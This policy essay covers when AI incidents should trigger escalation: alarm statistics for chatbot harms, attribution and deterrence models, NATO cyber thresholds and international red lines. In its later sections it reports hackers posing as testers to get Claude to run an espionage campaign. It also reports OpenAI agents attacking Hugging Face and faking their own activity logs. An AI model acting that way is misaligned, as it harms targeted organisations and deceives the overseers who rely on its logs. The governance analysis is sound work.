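Most incident laws apply only after harm is confirmed, as do three of the four clauses in SB 53. A developer may see someone steal a model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. Hospitals and police may see the damage without knowing that a model was involved. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before anyone confirms harm when severe and irreversible harm is likely, there is little time to intervene, and nobody can see both the danger and its results.

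A rule that judges incidents one at a time will also miss harm like that from the Grok images. Each image might rate a 2 or a 3, so none would lead to escalation by itself. But adding them up takes more than a total. The severity scale treats each category separately, so a case can rate 3 for privacy, 3 for abusive content and 3 for civil rights without ever reaching 4. It also makes no allowance for who the victims are. Nearly 10 per cent of the material that the research group AI Forensics recovered was sexual content involving minors, and the scale rates that no higher than the same harm to adults. (The figure describes what the researchers recovered, which may not be typical of everything Grok produced.)

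Grouping incidents works only if someone notices the connection in time. Analysts linked the parts of the Russian campaign months or years after they happened, too late for a 90-day window. They relied on intelligence work, journalism and audits of chatbots, because three of the four incidents left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems.

Some legal triggers are too hard to measure. The EU's AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. To use that as a trigger, a developer would have to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one, and work out what an infringement looks like in its data. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand and rehearsing them on real cases. One could be the number of complaints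 that a recruitment system rejected people because of a disability. That number would miss anyone who never learned why they were rejected, but officials could check it quickly.

The remaining problem, and the hardest to fix with better wording, is that some harms are standing conditions, which continue across a population without a single starting event. A chatbot used worldwide that harms a small share of its users will always have victims in more than one country, so the sixth check would trigger escalation every day. Officials would soon ignore the check. If they instead exempted the harm as normal, they would not notice when it got worse.

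### What does 0.07 per cent of users mean?

Gomez and colleagues base their example of a standing condition on an estimate that OpenAI published in October 2025. They report that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Elsewhere in the same work, they give a figure of over 560,000 that covers only psychosis and mania. The discrepancy would matter a great deal in a trigger, because a change of definition could raise or lower the count without any change in users' health.

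Some people in any large population are in crisis, and some of them will talk to a chatbot about it, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT harmed half a million people. To estimate the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how common these signs are among similar people who do not use it, or how the signs change after people start using it. ChatGPT may make some users worse and help others, and researchers could not see either effect in the total.

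Detection errors also matter when the condition is this rare. If the software that looks for these signs wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 (an invented rate), those errors alone would amount to 0.05 per cent of users, which is most of the 0.07 per cent. The software could also miss people who hide their distress, so the true share might be higher or lower than 0.07 per cent.

Anthropic has published a similar analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models. It looked for "disempowerment potential", such as a chatbot reinforcing a distorted view of reality. Severe forms appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in about 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. A trigger should detect this kind of change, though the study measured potential harm, and a shift in who used Claude could have contributed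 to the increase.

Nobody can rank the two companies from these numbers, because one company counts people per week and the other counts conversations. If each conversation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a severe problem, a person who had 20 conversations in a week would have about a 2 per cent chance of at least one severe problem.

The Grok case is simpler in one respect, because the model plainly made the images. But 6,700 images an hour was the peak rate, so multiplying it by the length of the episode would overstate the total. The figure also doesn't show how many of the images people would have made with another tool.

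Gomez and colleagues conclude that it is usually impossible to tell whether a particular person would have suffered psychological harm without the chatbot. They suggest checking whether a pattern of interaction produces harm at a rate different from the baseline. This requires adding up cases before judging them, as financial regulators already do.

### Two methods from finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to group IT failures that share a root cause and occur within a rolling six-month window, then compare their combined impact with the thresholds for a major incident. One threshold is 100,000 affected clients, so three outages that each affected 40,000 different clients would exceed it together, though none would alone. The firm would still have to check the other conditions, such as whether the outages affected a critical service.

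The six-month window is twice the longest one that Gomez and colleagues propose. A longer window catches more slow-moving problems, but it also includes more unrelated incidents, and somebody has to decide which ones share a cause. A bank can often trace an outage to one faulty server, but "the model flatters its users" is a much vaguer cause, and almost any distressing conversation might fit it.

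DORA's method still starts with incidents. But a tolerance is a stated limit on the rate or severity of a harm, so it can apply to a harm that never stops. The Bank of England requires firms to set an impact tolerance, the point at which disruption becomes intolerable, for each important service. Fraud monitoring uses a baseline instead, because banks always lose some money to fraud. Supervisors compare losses with that baseline and respond when they rise abnormally.

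An AI regulator would need both a limit on the rate of harm, to catch a rate that is high but steady, and a limit on change in that rate, to catch one that is low but has begun to climb.

Gomez and colleagues set out three steps for building such tolerances. Developers and regulators first agree on categories of harm. Developers then measure those harms continuously instead of publishing an occasional study, and the limits are set last. The order is sensible, but it could take years. Until then, each company in effect chooses its own normal level.

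### A hundred reports a week

Suppose a developer normally receives 100 reports a week of distressing conversations with its chatbot. If the reports are independent of each other, the weekly count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 10, the square root of 100. The developer sets its alarm at three standard deviations above normal, so more than 130 reports in a week will trigger it. If the chatbot doesn't change, chance alone will trigger the alarm about once in eleven years.

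If an update makes the chatbot 10 per cent more harmful, the average rises to 110. That rise of ten reports is one standard deviation, and the alarm is set at three, so it will sound in only about 3 per cent of weeks.

Pooling makes the rise easier to see because chance variation grows more slowly than the count. Over ten weeks the developer expects 1,000 reports, with a standard deviation of about 32, and the alarm sounds above 1,095. The update brings the expected total to 1,100, just past that level, and the chance of detection rises to about 55 per cent. In general, a proportional rise of r in an expected count of N stands out by

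r√N

standard deviations, which is 1 for a single week and 3.2 for ten.

Over ten weeks, the weekly alarm has about a 25 per cent chance of sounding at least once, which is still less than half of 55 per cent. Pooling a single week of reports from ten similar developers also gives a 55 per cent chance, provided that the same problem affects all of them.

| What happens | One developer, one week | One developer, ten weeks | Ten developers, one week |
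|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (false alarm) | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Lasting 10% rise at every developer | 3% | 55% | 55% |
| Lasting 10% rise at one developer only | 3% | 55% | 0.4% |
| 50% rise at one developer for one week | 95% | 8% | 8% |

The bottom two rows show that pooling can hide harm. Pooling data from ten developers almost completely hides a small problem at one of them if the other nine are unaffected. Pooling data over time hides a short, sharp spike among nine ordinary weeks, though the weekly alarm would nearly always catch it. A regulator should therefore run several alarms at once and accept a few more false alarms.

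Waiting also means that more people are affected before the developer responds. The update produces about 100 extra reports over ten weeks. If only one affected user in ten reports anything, about 1,000 extra people will have had a distressing conversation by then, and the chance that the pooled alarm has gone off will be slightly better than even. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the developer would have to pool about 23 weeks of reports.

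Pooling data across companies is faster, but the companies have to count the same thing, and OpenAI's "risk factors" only partly overlap with Anthropic's "disempowerment potential". Gomez and colleagues suggest that developers share totals and trends through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, so that they would not have to hand over users' conversations.

### Finding the group that is harmed

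Someone still has to add up the individual reports to detect a pattern across them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) finds that many reporting systems do not deliberately aggregate reports, and that these systems appear to have had little effect beyond the individual reports. For example, a complaints office can resolve every case without noticing that most of them came from the same kind of person.

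Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, offer a way to notice. They compare a group's share of the reports, μ, with its share of the people who use the system, μ₀. They flag the group once there is enough evidence that

μ > βμ₀,

where β is a chosen multiple, such as 2. If teenagers were 10 per cent of a chatbot's users, the test would look for evidence that they were behind more than 20 per cent of the reports.

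A group might complain more than others. Suppose it appears in the reports at β times its share of users, and its ratio of reports to actual harm is at most b times the ratio for everyone. Then its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, if β is 1.75 and the group over-reports by no more than 25 per cent, its risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. b cannot be calculated from the reports alone, so someone has to estimate or assume it.

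The method also accounts for repeated checks, which make a false alarm more likely, as they did with nuclear tests. Over ten years of weekly checks, the simple alarm has a nearly 60 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Dai and colleagues set a stricter threshold to allow for checking after every report and testing many groups at once. If the assumptions hold, the chance of ever flagging a group wrongly then stays below a chosen limit.

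They tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. With β set to 2 and the limit on false flags set to 10 per cent, three versions of the test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 69 reports, between February 22 and March 28, 2021. The tests would have flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month the United States authorised the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

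That is quick, but the researchers ran the test afterwards and already knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that early case studies could have pointed a database's managers to myocarditis. For chatbots, the equivalent might be a few doctors describing similar patients.

The test would not detect the 10 per cent rise in the example if the rise affected everyone equally, because every group's share of the reports would stay the same. It therefore works best alongside an alarm on the total number of reports. The test also requires data on each group's share of users. OpenAI already predicts users' ages for its child-safety measures, so it could probably supply that share for teenagers if a regulator asked.

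### What breaks the alarm

Changing user numbers are the simplest problem. If the chatbot gains 10 per cent more users and is no more dangerous than before, reports rise to 110 a week and the ten-week alarm has a 55 per cent chance of sounding falsely. If users fall by 10 per cent while the risk to each rises by 10 per cent, reports fall to 99 a week and the alarm misses the increased risk.

Dividing reports by users fixes both cases, though dividing by hours of use would be better if people also spend longer talking to the chatbot. But if the rate stays at 0.07 per cent while a service grows from 700 million weekly users to 1.4 billion, the number of people showing these signs doubles from 490,000 to 980,000. A tolerance for a fast-growing product should therefore limit the number of people affected as well as the rate.

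Publicity changes the share of harmed users who report. Suppose 10 in 100 harmed users normally file a report, and a newspaper story about a lawsuit raises this to 11. Reports rise by 10% even though harm has not changed. A developer could reduce reports by moving its report button to a less visible page. Comparing groups still works when publicity reaches everyone equally, because each group's share of reports stays the same, but a story aimed at parents could make teenagers look more at risk than they are.

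News stories also make reports arrive in bunches, so the reports are no longer independent. If the real standard deviation is 20 instead of 10, the weekly alarm at 130 will sound about once every 15 weeks even when nothing is wrong. Raising the threshold to 160 would roughly restore the old rate of false alarms but make a 10 per cent rise almost impossible to detect.

Developers can search conversations directly instead of relying on reports, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Their counts then depend on the detection software, so an update to it can look like a change in the harm. Developers could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks to tell the two apart.

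A baseline that already contains the harm is harder to correct. If the chatbot itself causes 30 of the original 100 weekly reports, an alarm that responds only to change will not detect those 30 while they continue at the same rate. Updating the baseline makes this worse, because later increases become part of it too. Suppose reports grow by 3 per cent every ten weeks, and the developer compares each ten-week total with the previous one. At first, each comparison has only about a 2 per cent chance of setting off the alarm, yet reports double in about four and a half years. If the developer instead kept the original baseline of 1,000 reports per ten weeks, the alarm would have about an 80 per cent chance of sounding at the check 40 weeks later.

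Keeping the original baseline deals with slow growth but not with the 30 reports that were there from the start. For those, a regulator needs a limit on the level of harm that is based on something other than the product's own history, such as the rate among similar people who don't use it. Gomez and colleagues warn that without agreed tolerances developers set their own baselines, and OpenAI's 0.07 per cent could easily become one. An alarm that used that figure as its baseline would not go off even if the chatbot had caused every case in it.

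## What should a trigger require when the cause or the culprit is disputed?

An alarm based on weekly reports about a chatbot can go off before anyone knows whether the chatbot made its users ill. Officials then have to decide how much they need to know before they act. People usually call this the problem of attribution. The term covers four separate questions, and officials can carry out most responses without answering all four.

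### Four questions in one word

- Was an AI system involved at all?
- Did it make a difference, or would the same harm have happened without it?
- Which model was it, and which company developed it?
- Did a person or a state direct it?

Investigators can learn in any order whether AI was involved, which model was used, and who was responsible. Police might trace an attack to a foreign intelligence service without learning which model it used. In July 2026, Hugging Face recognized that AI agents were attacking it and stopped the attack before OpenAI worked out that the agents were its own.

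| Response | What the responder needs to know |
|---|---|
| Block the attack, save the evidence, warn others | That an AI system is probably involved, and sometimes not even that |
| Suspend or withdraw a model | Which model it is |
| Make the developer pay compensation | Which model it is, and that it made a difference |
| Prosecute a person or punish a state | Who directed it |

Containment needs the least evidence about the cause or culprit, though how much depends on where it happens. A victim can block hostile traffic without identifying the model behind it, but switching off the model requires knowing which one it is. Punishing a hacker may not require proof that the model made any difference, because breaking into a bank is a crime whether or not the hacker used a model.

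An attack will continue while investigators work if the rule requires all four answers before anyone may act. But somebody will eventually punish the wrong country if the first answer alone is enough to justify any response.

### A model of deterrence with an uncertain culprit

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models how doubt about the culprit affects deterrence. The game has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and it decides whether to do so. The defender sees only a signal, which represents all its evidence, such as the systems attacked, the location of the servers and the style of the code. One possible signal is that nothing unusual has happened. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

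A trigger can fire on a false alarm, miss a real attack or direct the response at the wrong attacker. In 1998 the US Defense Department found that somebody was taking data from military computers through Abu Dhabi. It blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

Let the cost of suffering retaliation be 1. An attacker strikes when its gain, x, is greater than the extra risk of punishment that striking brings:

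x > Σ [π(s) − π₀(s)] r(s).

Here π(s) is the chance of signal s if this attacker strikes, π₀(s) is the chance of s if nobody strikes, and r(s) is the chance that the defender responds to s by striking this attacker. The sum runs over all signals.

The defender gets a benefit y from retaliating but pays an extra cost of 1 if it hits an innocent party. If β is the probability that a suspect is guilty, it retaliates when

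β > 1 − y.

A defender with a benefit of 0.25 therefore has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

β depends on how often each suspect attacks, as well as on the forensic evidence. Suppose attacks by two countries leave identical traces, and one country attacks nine times as often as the other. After any attack, the defender will be 90 per cent sure that the busier country did it, so the quieter one can attack at almost no risk. When one suspect becomes more aggressive, the others come under less suspicion and attack more as well. American authorities say that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was already a prime suspect because of its earlier attacks.

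This protection has limits. If every attacker doubles its attacks, each one looks at least as guilty as before and faces at least as much retaliation. The game therefore has a single equilibrium, unlike many models of crime waves, where crime can settle at either a low or a high level.

The same reasoning could apply to AI developers if x is the money a company saves by running its agents with weak controls. A developer with many known incidents would attract suspicion after any unexplained break-in, so its competitors would have less reason to spend money on controls. But the comparison works only if companies weigh the savings against the risk of being caught, and it doesn't cover accidents that no reasonable spending would have prevented.

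### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Better evidence might seem bound to help the defender. In the model it often does, but there are exceptions.

| Change | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Helps |
| Detecting attacks that the defender used to miss and can pin on the right culprit | Helps |
| Detecting more attacks of every kind, with no change in how well the defender tells culprits apart | Helps |
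| Detecting more attacks whose culprit is hard to identify | Can hurt |
| Finding near-certain proof of some attacks when weaker evidence already led to retaliation | Can hurt |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the problem of unclear culprits with a hypothetical in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are possible attackers. In any period, each possible attacker has a one-in-three chance of getting an opportunity to attack. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked, and it misses a third of each country's attacks. Detected Israeli attacks always look Israeli, while detected Saudi attacks look Saudi half the time and Israeli otherwise. Iran is 76 per cent sure that Israel is responsible for an Israeli-looking attack and certain that Saudi Arabia is responsible for a Saudi-looking one, so it retaliates after both. As a result, Israel takes 80 per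 cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent.

Now suppose Iran starts to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. A Saudi-looking attack becomes weak evidence of Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. More of the Israeli-looking attacks are then Saudi, so Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt falls below 75 per cent and it stops retaliating altogether. Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can, and the chance of an attack in any period rises from 43 to 67 per cent.

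Near-certain proof can do harm in a different way. Suppose American investigators discover a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack from a North Korean server without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm than before, so the United States becomes less willing to respond to it. In the numerical example, the share of opportunities North Korea takes to attack rises from a quarter to a third.

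Regulators should still look for AI incidents whose source they may never find. The model covers only deterrence, but detecting an attack also lets the victim stop it. For any given number of attacks, the defender is better off knowing more. But a trigger should not depend on one kind of proof, because people will soon treat its absence as evidence of innocence.

### What commitment changes

Schelling studied how to make a threat believable when everyone knew who had attacked. Baliga and colleagues find that committing in advance also helps when the culprit is uncertain, even though they assume the defender is willing to punish a proven one. A defender that decides after an attack can no longer deter it, so it ignores deterrence and retaliates too little. If the defender can commit beforehand, some attackers strike less often and none strike more.

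The best commitment can be harsher after strong evidence and more lenient after weak evidence. In one example, a weak signal appears a third of the time whether or not anyone attacks. A strong signal appears after half of attacks and in a sixth of the periods when nobody attacks. A defender without a commitment retaliates half the time after either signal. The best commitment is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong signal and never after the weak one. Attacking then raises an attacker's risk of punishment by 25 percentage points instead of 17, and the chance of punishing an innocent party when nobody attacks drops from 25 to 12.5 per cent.

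In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) advise the United States to retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and to hold back when it isn't. They also recommend directing extra threats at the adversaries that are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

### Cyberattacks and Article 5

NATO has faced these doubts in practice. In September 2014 its leaders declared that Article 5, the alliance's promise of mutual defence, could apply to a cyberattack, but they did not set a threshold. That November, Sorin Ducaru, the NATO official responsible for emerging threats, said there was "no predetermined threshold", according to Breaking Defense's *NATO Hews to Strategic Ambiguity on Cyber Deterrence* (2014).

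At their Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO allies said that "significant malicious cumulative cyber activities" might amount to an armed attack. Their communiqué leaves that decision to the North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, case by case (The Register, 2021). When Reuters asked in February 2022 how serious an attack would have to be, a NATO official declined to speculate and called it a "political decision" (Pearson and Landay, 2022).

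Albania, a member since 2009, came close to testing this a few months later. On July 15, 2022, hackers attacked its government's computer systems, destroying data and disrupting services. Almost 95 per cent of government services are online, and the government had to take its websites down, according to Codreanu in *NATO's Approach to Cybersecurity*. A group calling itself HomeLand Justice claimed responsibility. Its members claimed to be Albanian citizens angry that the country was sheltering about 3,000 Iranian dissidents, according to The Cipher Brief's *Iranian-Backed Attacks on Albania Highlights Need for Cyber Capacity*.

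Finding the culprit took most of the summer. Prime Minister Edi Rama could not name one in July. Microsoft, which the government had hired to investigate, blamed Iran almost two months after the attack, Global Voices reports. American investigators had also spent weeks in the country, according to the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on Iran's Cyberattack against Albania* (2022). On September 7, 54 days after the attack, Rama announced that Albania was cutting diplomatic relations with Iran. The government said it had "indisputable evidence" that Iran had used four groups in the attack. Iran called the decision unfounded, according to Zaimi's *Iran's Balkan front* (2022).

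Rama later said that his government had considered invoking Article 5. *Albania weighed invoking NATO's Article 5 over Iranian cyberattack* (Dissent, 2022) reproduces part of Politico's report, which says that no member had ever invoked it over a cyberattack. Albania decided against it and did not ask for one of NATO's rapid response teams either, although these are supposed to be available within 24 hours. NATO condemned the attack and noted that Albania and "other Allies" had attributed it to Iran, without making the accusation itself.

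Doubt about the culprit can't be the whole explanation, because Albania said it had none. The level of harm was less clear. In the statement collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Rama called the damage minimal compared with what the attackers had wanted. A threshold based on deaths would have excluded the attack, while one based on interrupted public services might have included it.

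### Should the alliance name a level?

David van Weel, then a NATO assistant secretary-general, defended keeping the alliance's threshold vague in The Christian Science Monitor's *With Russian hackers in mind, NATO takes hard look at cyber strategy*. He said attackers had assumed they would probably be fine if they stopped short of disabling a whole country's infrastructure, and he wanted to remove that assurance: "I'm making it less defined. Sorry for that." A published level of damage would also put pressure on NATO to retaliate while it was still unsure who was responsible.

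Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) offer some theoretical support for keeping an attacker guessing. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, they find that a defender that cannot be sure who attacked it may do better by sending noisy signals about its ability to retaliate. But the defender might still gain from being clear about what would provoke retaliation.

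If the alliance has never invoked Article 5 over a cyberattack, attackers may also reasonably guess that the real threshold is very high. A bipartisan group of American senators, quoted by Baliga and colleagues, called the lack of clear consequences an "open invitation" to keep attacking. The idea of cumulative attacks adds to the confusion, because it is unclear whether ransomware or espionage would count towards the total, or whether the attacks would have to happen within a limited time (Defense One, 2021). NATO's press office told the magazine that the change did not lower the threshold because no clearly defined threshold existed. That is accurate, but it does little to help a member decide whether to ask for support.

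Uncertain evidence also makes it harder for allies to agree. An attack is worthwhile only if the chance of a response is low enough, as with a tripwire force. In the simple model in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), the voting rule is the only part of that condition the alliance fully controls. NATO decides by consensus. If each of the 30 countries that were members in 2022 had an independent 98 per cent chance of accepting the evidence, there would be only a 55 per cent chance that all of them accepted it. Real allies share intelligence and influence each other, so this figure overstates the problem, but a single doubtful government can still block a response.

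I think NATO should set a threshold for helping the victim and leave the threshold for retaliation undefined. If help were triggered by mistake, NATO would waste some money and experts' time, but it wouldn't punish an innocent country. With a preset threshold, NATO could send a response team after an attack like the one on Albania without the government having to ask.

NATO can already take some steps without naming a culprit. Under Article 4, any member can call for consultations if it feels threatened. Belfer Center's *NATO's Article 5 Explained* lists nine cases, with responses ranging from a statement of condemnation to sending aircraft. Even Article 5 might not require a named culprit. Lieber Institute's *The "Aggregated" Accumulation of Events Doctrine* imagines a 2031 meeting at which the alliance counts three attacks together and invokes the article after finding that they were "directed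 from abroad". That finding would justify helping the victims, but the allies would still have to work out whom to punish, especially if a different culprit was behind each attack.

### The espionage campaign run with Claude

AI may make culprits easier or harder to identify. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that AI could help investigators by sifting large amounts of complex evidence. But many attackers may use similar AI tools, and an AI system may be able to imitate another attacker's style.

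The first widely reported test came in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The company had detected suspicious activity two months earlier and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, summarises the main claims. The hackers told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. They targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation by itself.

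Some of these claims answer the four questions much better than others. Anthropic was well placed to know that Claude was involved, because it could see what its own model had done. The targets could compare its account with their own records. It is harder to tell whether Claude made a difference. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is the share of the work Claude did, and a well-funded intelligence service might have done the same work with more people. The claim that China directed the campaign is the hardest for an outsider to test and has the most serious consequences.

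Critics wanted evidence that others could use. Security companies such as Mandiant and CrowdStrike usually publish technical traces of an attack, including server addresses and digital fingerprints of malicious files, which others can search for in their own systems. *Anthropic's AI Attack Story*, a critical blog post, objects that Anthropic's announcement contained no addresses, fingerprints, sample commands or logs. The objection matters even if everything Anthropic wrote is true, because a bank not on the company's list could not have checked whether the same hackers had entered its systems.

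Anthropic did share more information with some parties than with the public. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that the company notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. The company also banned the accounts and improved its detection systems.

None of those steps depended on China's guilt. If the hackers had been a criminal gang posing as a Chinese group, Anthropic would still have been right to ban them. But a government considering sanctions against China would have needed access to the underlying evidence and a way to test it, ideally against independent intelligence. Anthropic had reasons to play down the misuse of its product, but also to play it up, since the story advertised how capable Claude was.

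### Matching the response to the evidence

A trigger for disputed incidents could set a separate standard of evidence for each response. Baliga and colleagues provide a way to think about the levels when they give the defender a choice of weapons. A response with benefit y, which costs z if it hits an innocent party, is worth using when the probability of guilt is above

1 − y/z.

The standard should therefore be higher when a mistake would do more damage relative to the benefit of acting. The design below follows this principle, but its time limits are illustrative.

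| Evidence | Response | Protection against mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Signs that an AI system is taking part in an attack, such as commands arriving faster than a person could type them | Victims block the attack; every developer whose model might be responsible saves its logs and searches them within 24 hours | The duty falls on all of them equally, and nobody accuses anyone |
| A particular model is more likely than not to be involved | Its developer suspends the accounts or abilities concerned for up to seven days | The suspension ends early if the developer shows that its model was not involved, and renewing it takes new evidence |
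| Outside investigators confirm which model it was and that it made a difference | Longer restrictions, better safeguards, compensation | The developer can appeal |
| Two independent lines of evidence, at least one from neither the developer nor the victim, show who directed the attack | Prosecution or sanctions | Other governments can examine the evidence |

In the model, giving officials a milder option can weaken deterrence, although adding a harsher one always strengthens it. Suppose sanctions bring a benefit of 5 but do 20 in harm if they hit the wrong country, so they are worth imposing above 75 per cent certainty. A formal protest brings a benefit of 2 and does 4 in harm if mistaken, so it is worth making above 50 per cent. With both available, officials do better with the protest until they are 81 per cent sure. The protest adds a response between 50 and 75 per cent, but it replaces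 sanctions between 75 and 81. If most evidence leaves officials in that upper range, attackers have less to fear than if sanctions were the only option.

In the model, the defender must choose one response, but a real government can protest in July and impose sanctions in September. The rule should therefore require officials to keep investigating after the early steps and to reconsider punishment when new evidence arrives. Otherwise, officials could use a seven-day suspension as an excuse to close the case.

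### Delay

Albania's 54 days show how long it can take to gather evidence for the strongest response. The delay matters less if blocking an attack and helping the victim don't have to wait for that evidence. Victims would have to start blocking immediately, because even the 24 hours in the table would be too long to wait for developers to search their logs.

Delaying punishment can still weaken its effect. Altman's work on red lines suggests that a violator's fear of retaliation fades within days, so a government that takes two months to identify the culprit will have missed that period. It could recover some of the effect by announcing early that it is investigating and setting a date for publishing its findings. But it shouldn't promise to punish somebody by that date, because that would push investigators towards the most obvious suspect, whom the real attacker may be imitating.

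### False flags

Baliga and colleagues extend their model to allow one attacker to imitate another. Other things being equal, the attacker prefers to imitate a suspect that is aggressive and easy to imitate, and whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify. The defender has good reason to believe evidence that points to such a suspect. An AI developer with a recent record of escaped agents and a recognisable model would be a good candidate for imitation.

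Under the graduated design, a successful forgery could still cause a suspension. A rival might stage an attack to stop a competitor's model for a week before an important launch. The first step offers no such advantage, because every developer has to search its logs. The suspension covers only the accounts or abilities concerned, and the developer can end it by showing that its model wasn't involved. These limits reduce the damage but don't eliminate it, and a developer targeted by several forgeries in a row would have a fair complaint.

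Requiring two independent sources before imposing sanctions should make it harder to forge enough evidence, because a forger would have to deceive both. Officials would need to check that the sources are independent. Three security companies that all relied on the same server address would count as one line of evidence. Similarly, the Defense Department's investigators in 1998 could have found many records leading to Abu Dhabi without having a second independent source.

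Identifying the model also does little to identify the person using it. If hackers in one country pay for an American company's model through accounts in another, the evidence may prove which model they used but point to the wrong culprit.

### Developers who control the logs

The best evidence about what a model did is usually in its developer's logs, and the developer may have the most to lose from what they show. It could search the logs carelessly, hand over only some of them, or delete them. An honest developer can also be misled. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs.

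Developers could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, before anyone knows which logs will matter. The fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if someone later edits the file. Investigators could then tell whether the logs they received were the originals, and the outside body would not see users' conversations. Fingerprints would not catch entries that were false when the system first wrote them, so investigators would also need the victim's records and network records from the companies that carried the traffic.

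The rule must also cover missing logs. If suspension depends on a match in the developer's records, a company can avoid suspension by keeping poor records, and the lack of a match will make it look innocent, as with the North Korean snippet. A better default is to treat a developer that cannot produce its logs as if the logs supported the other evidence against it, which would give companies a reason to keep complete records. This is harsh on a small company that loses a disk, so it should apply to temporary suspensions and never to criminal guilt.

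Such a default cannot work for models whose weights anyone can download. Users run these models on their own computers, so the developers have no usage logs and cannot suspend access. Investigators would have to identify the model from traces left on the victim's systems, and they could stop only the person running it.

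## Could governments agree on thresholds for responding to AI emergencies?

People can run a downloaded model in any country, so no single government can stop a dangerous one once it has spread. Several groups have therefore asked governments to agree in advance on what would be too dangerous and how to respond. Their proposals differ most in who would check whether somebody had crossed the threshold.

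| Proposal | Trigger | Who verifies | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A developer cannot show that its system will respect an agreed prohibition | Regulators, possibly with an international technical body | The developer keeps the system off the market |
| Athens Roundtable | Milestones in a model's abilities, still undefined | Licensed independent testers | Tighter restrictions, a slowdown or a stop |
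| Frontier safety policies for China | Capability thresholds in policies that the law would require | Developers, regulators and independent evaluators | Safeguards planned in advance |
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | A rival state's bid for dominance through AI | Each state's own intelligence services | Sabotage of the project |

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call, launched on September 22, 2025, urged governments to reach a political agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel Prize winners, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

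These red lines prohibit certain uses of AI, such as mass surveillance in public places, and certain behaviours by AI systems, such as copying themselves without human approval. Before releasing a system, a developer would have to show that it will not cross the red lines on behaviour.

The article suggests defining each limit by marking out clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behavior, then using case studies to narrow the range of unclear cases between them. This method suits self-replication, because copying is an identifiable act. It is harder to apply to "power-seeking", because a system that requests more computing power may only need it for its assigned task.

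The call names no specific red line, and critics said it was too vague. They argued that a red line should be an identifiable point at which governments take drastic action, while the campaign's examples read like ordinary targets for regulation. For instance, AI systems already impersonate people, so a red line against impersonation may already have been crossed. They also worried that signatories had endorsed very different things without realising it.

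Supporters replied that the wording has to come out of negotiations, and that including one specific line in the text could have made the project fail. They added that even an arbitrary number can be useful, such as limiting an aircraft or nuclear plant to a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. A technical body could set similar limits for AI and revise them as the science improved.

I find about half of this reply convincing. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests was fairly arbitrary too, but both governments had some means of measuring an explosion when they signed. Nobody can measure the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe. To show with 95 per cent confidence, from experience alone, that the chance is below 1 in 10,000, a model would have to run for about 30,000 years without a catastrophe, or twenty models would have to run side by side for 1,500 years.

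Regulators would instead have to rely on an argument about how the system works. The article on the OECD's site concedes that the developers of many current language models probably can't provide one. If governments applied the rule strictly, they would have to keep many existing models off the market, which makes a quick agreement unlikely.

By early October 2026, no government announcement had amounted to the agreement the call asked for. The last opportunity supporters had identified before the deadline was the G20 summit in the United States on December 14 and 15.

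### From a call to specific lines

In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met at the Athens Roundtable in London to work on specific limits for AI risk. In a closed-door session held by The Future Society, a non-profit, they discussed seven areas, including weapons, loss of control and harm to children. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, the non-profit's summary of the session, cautions that its proposals had notable support but not full consensus.

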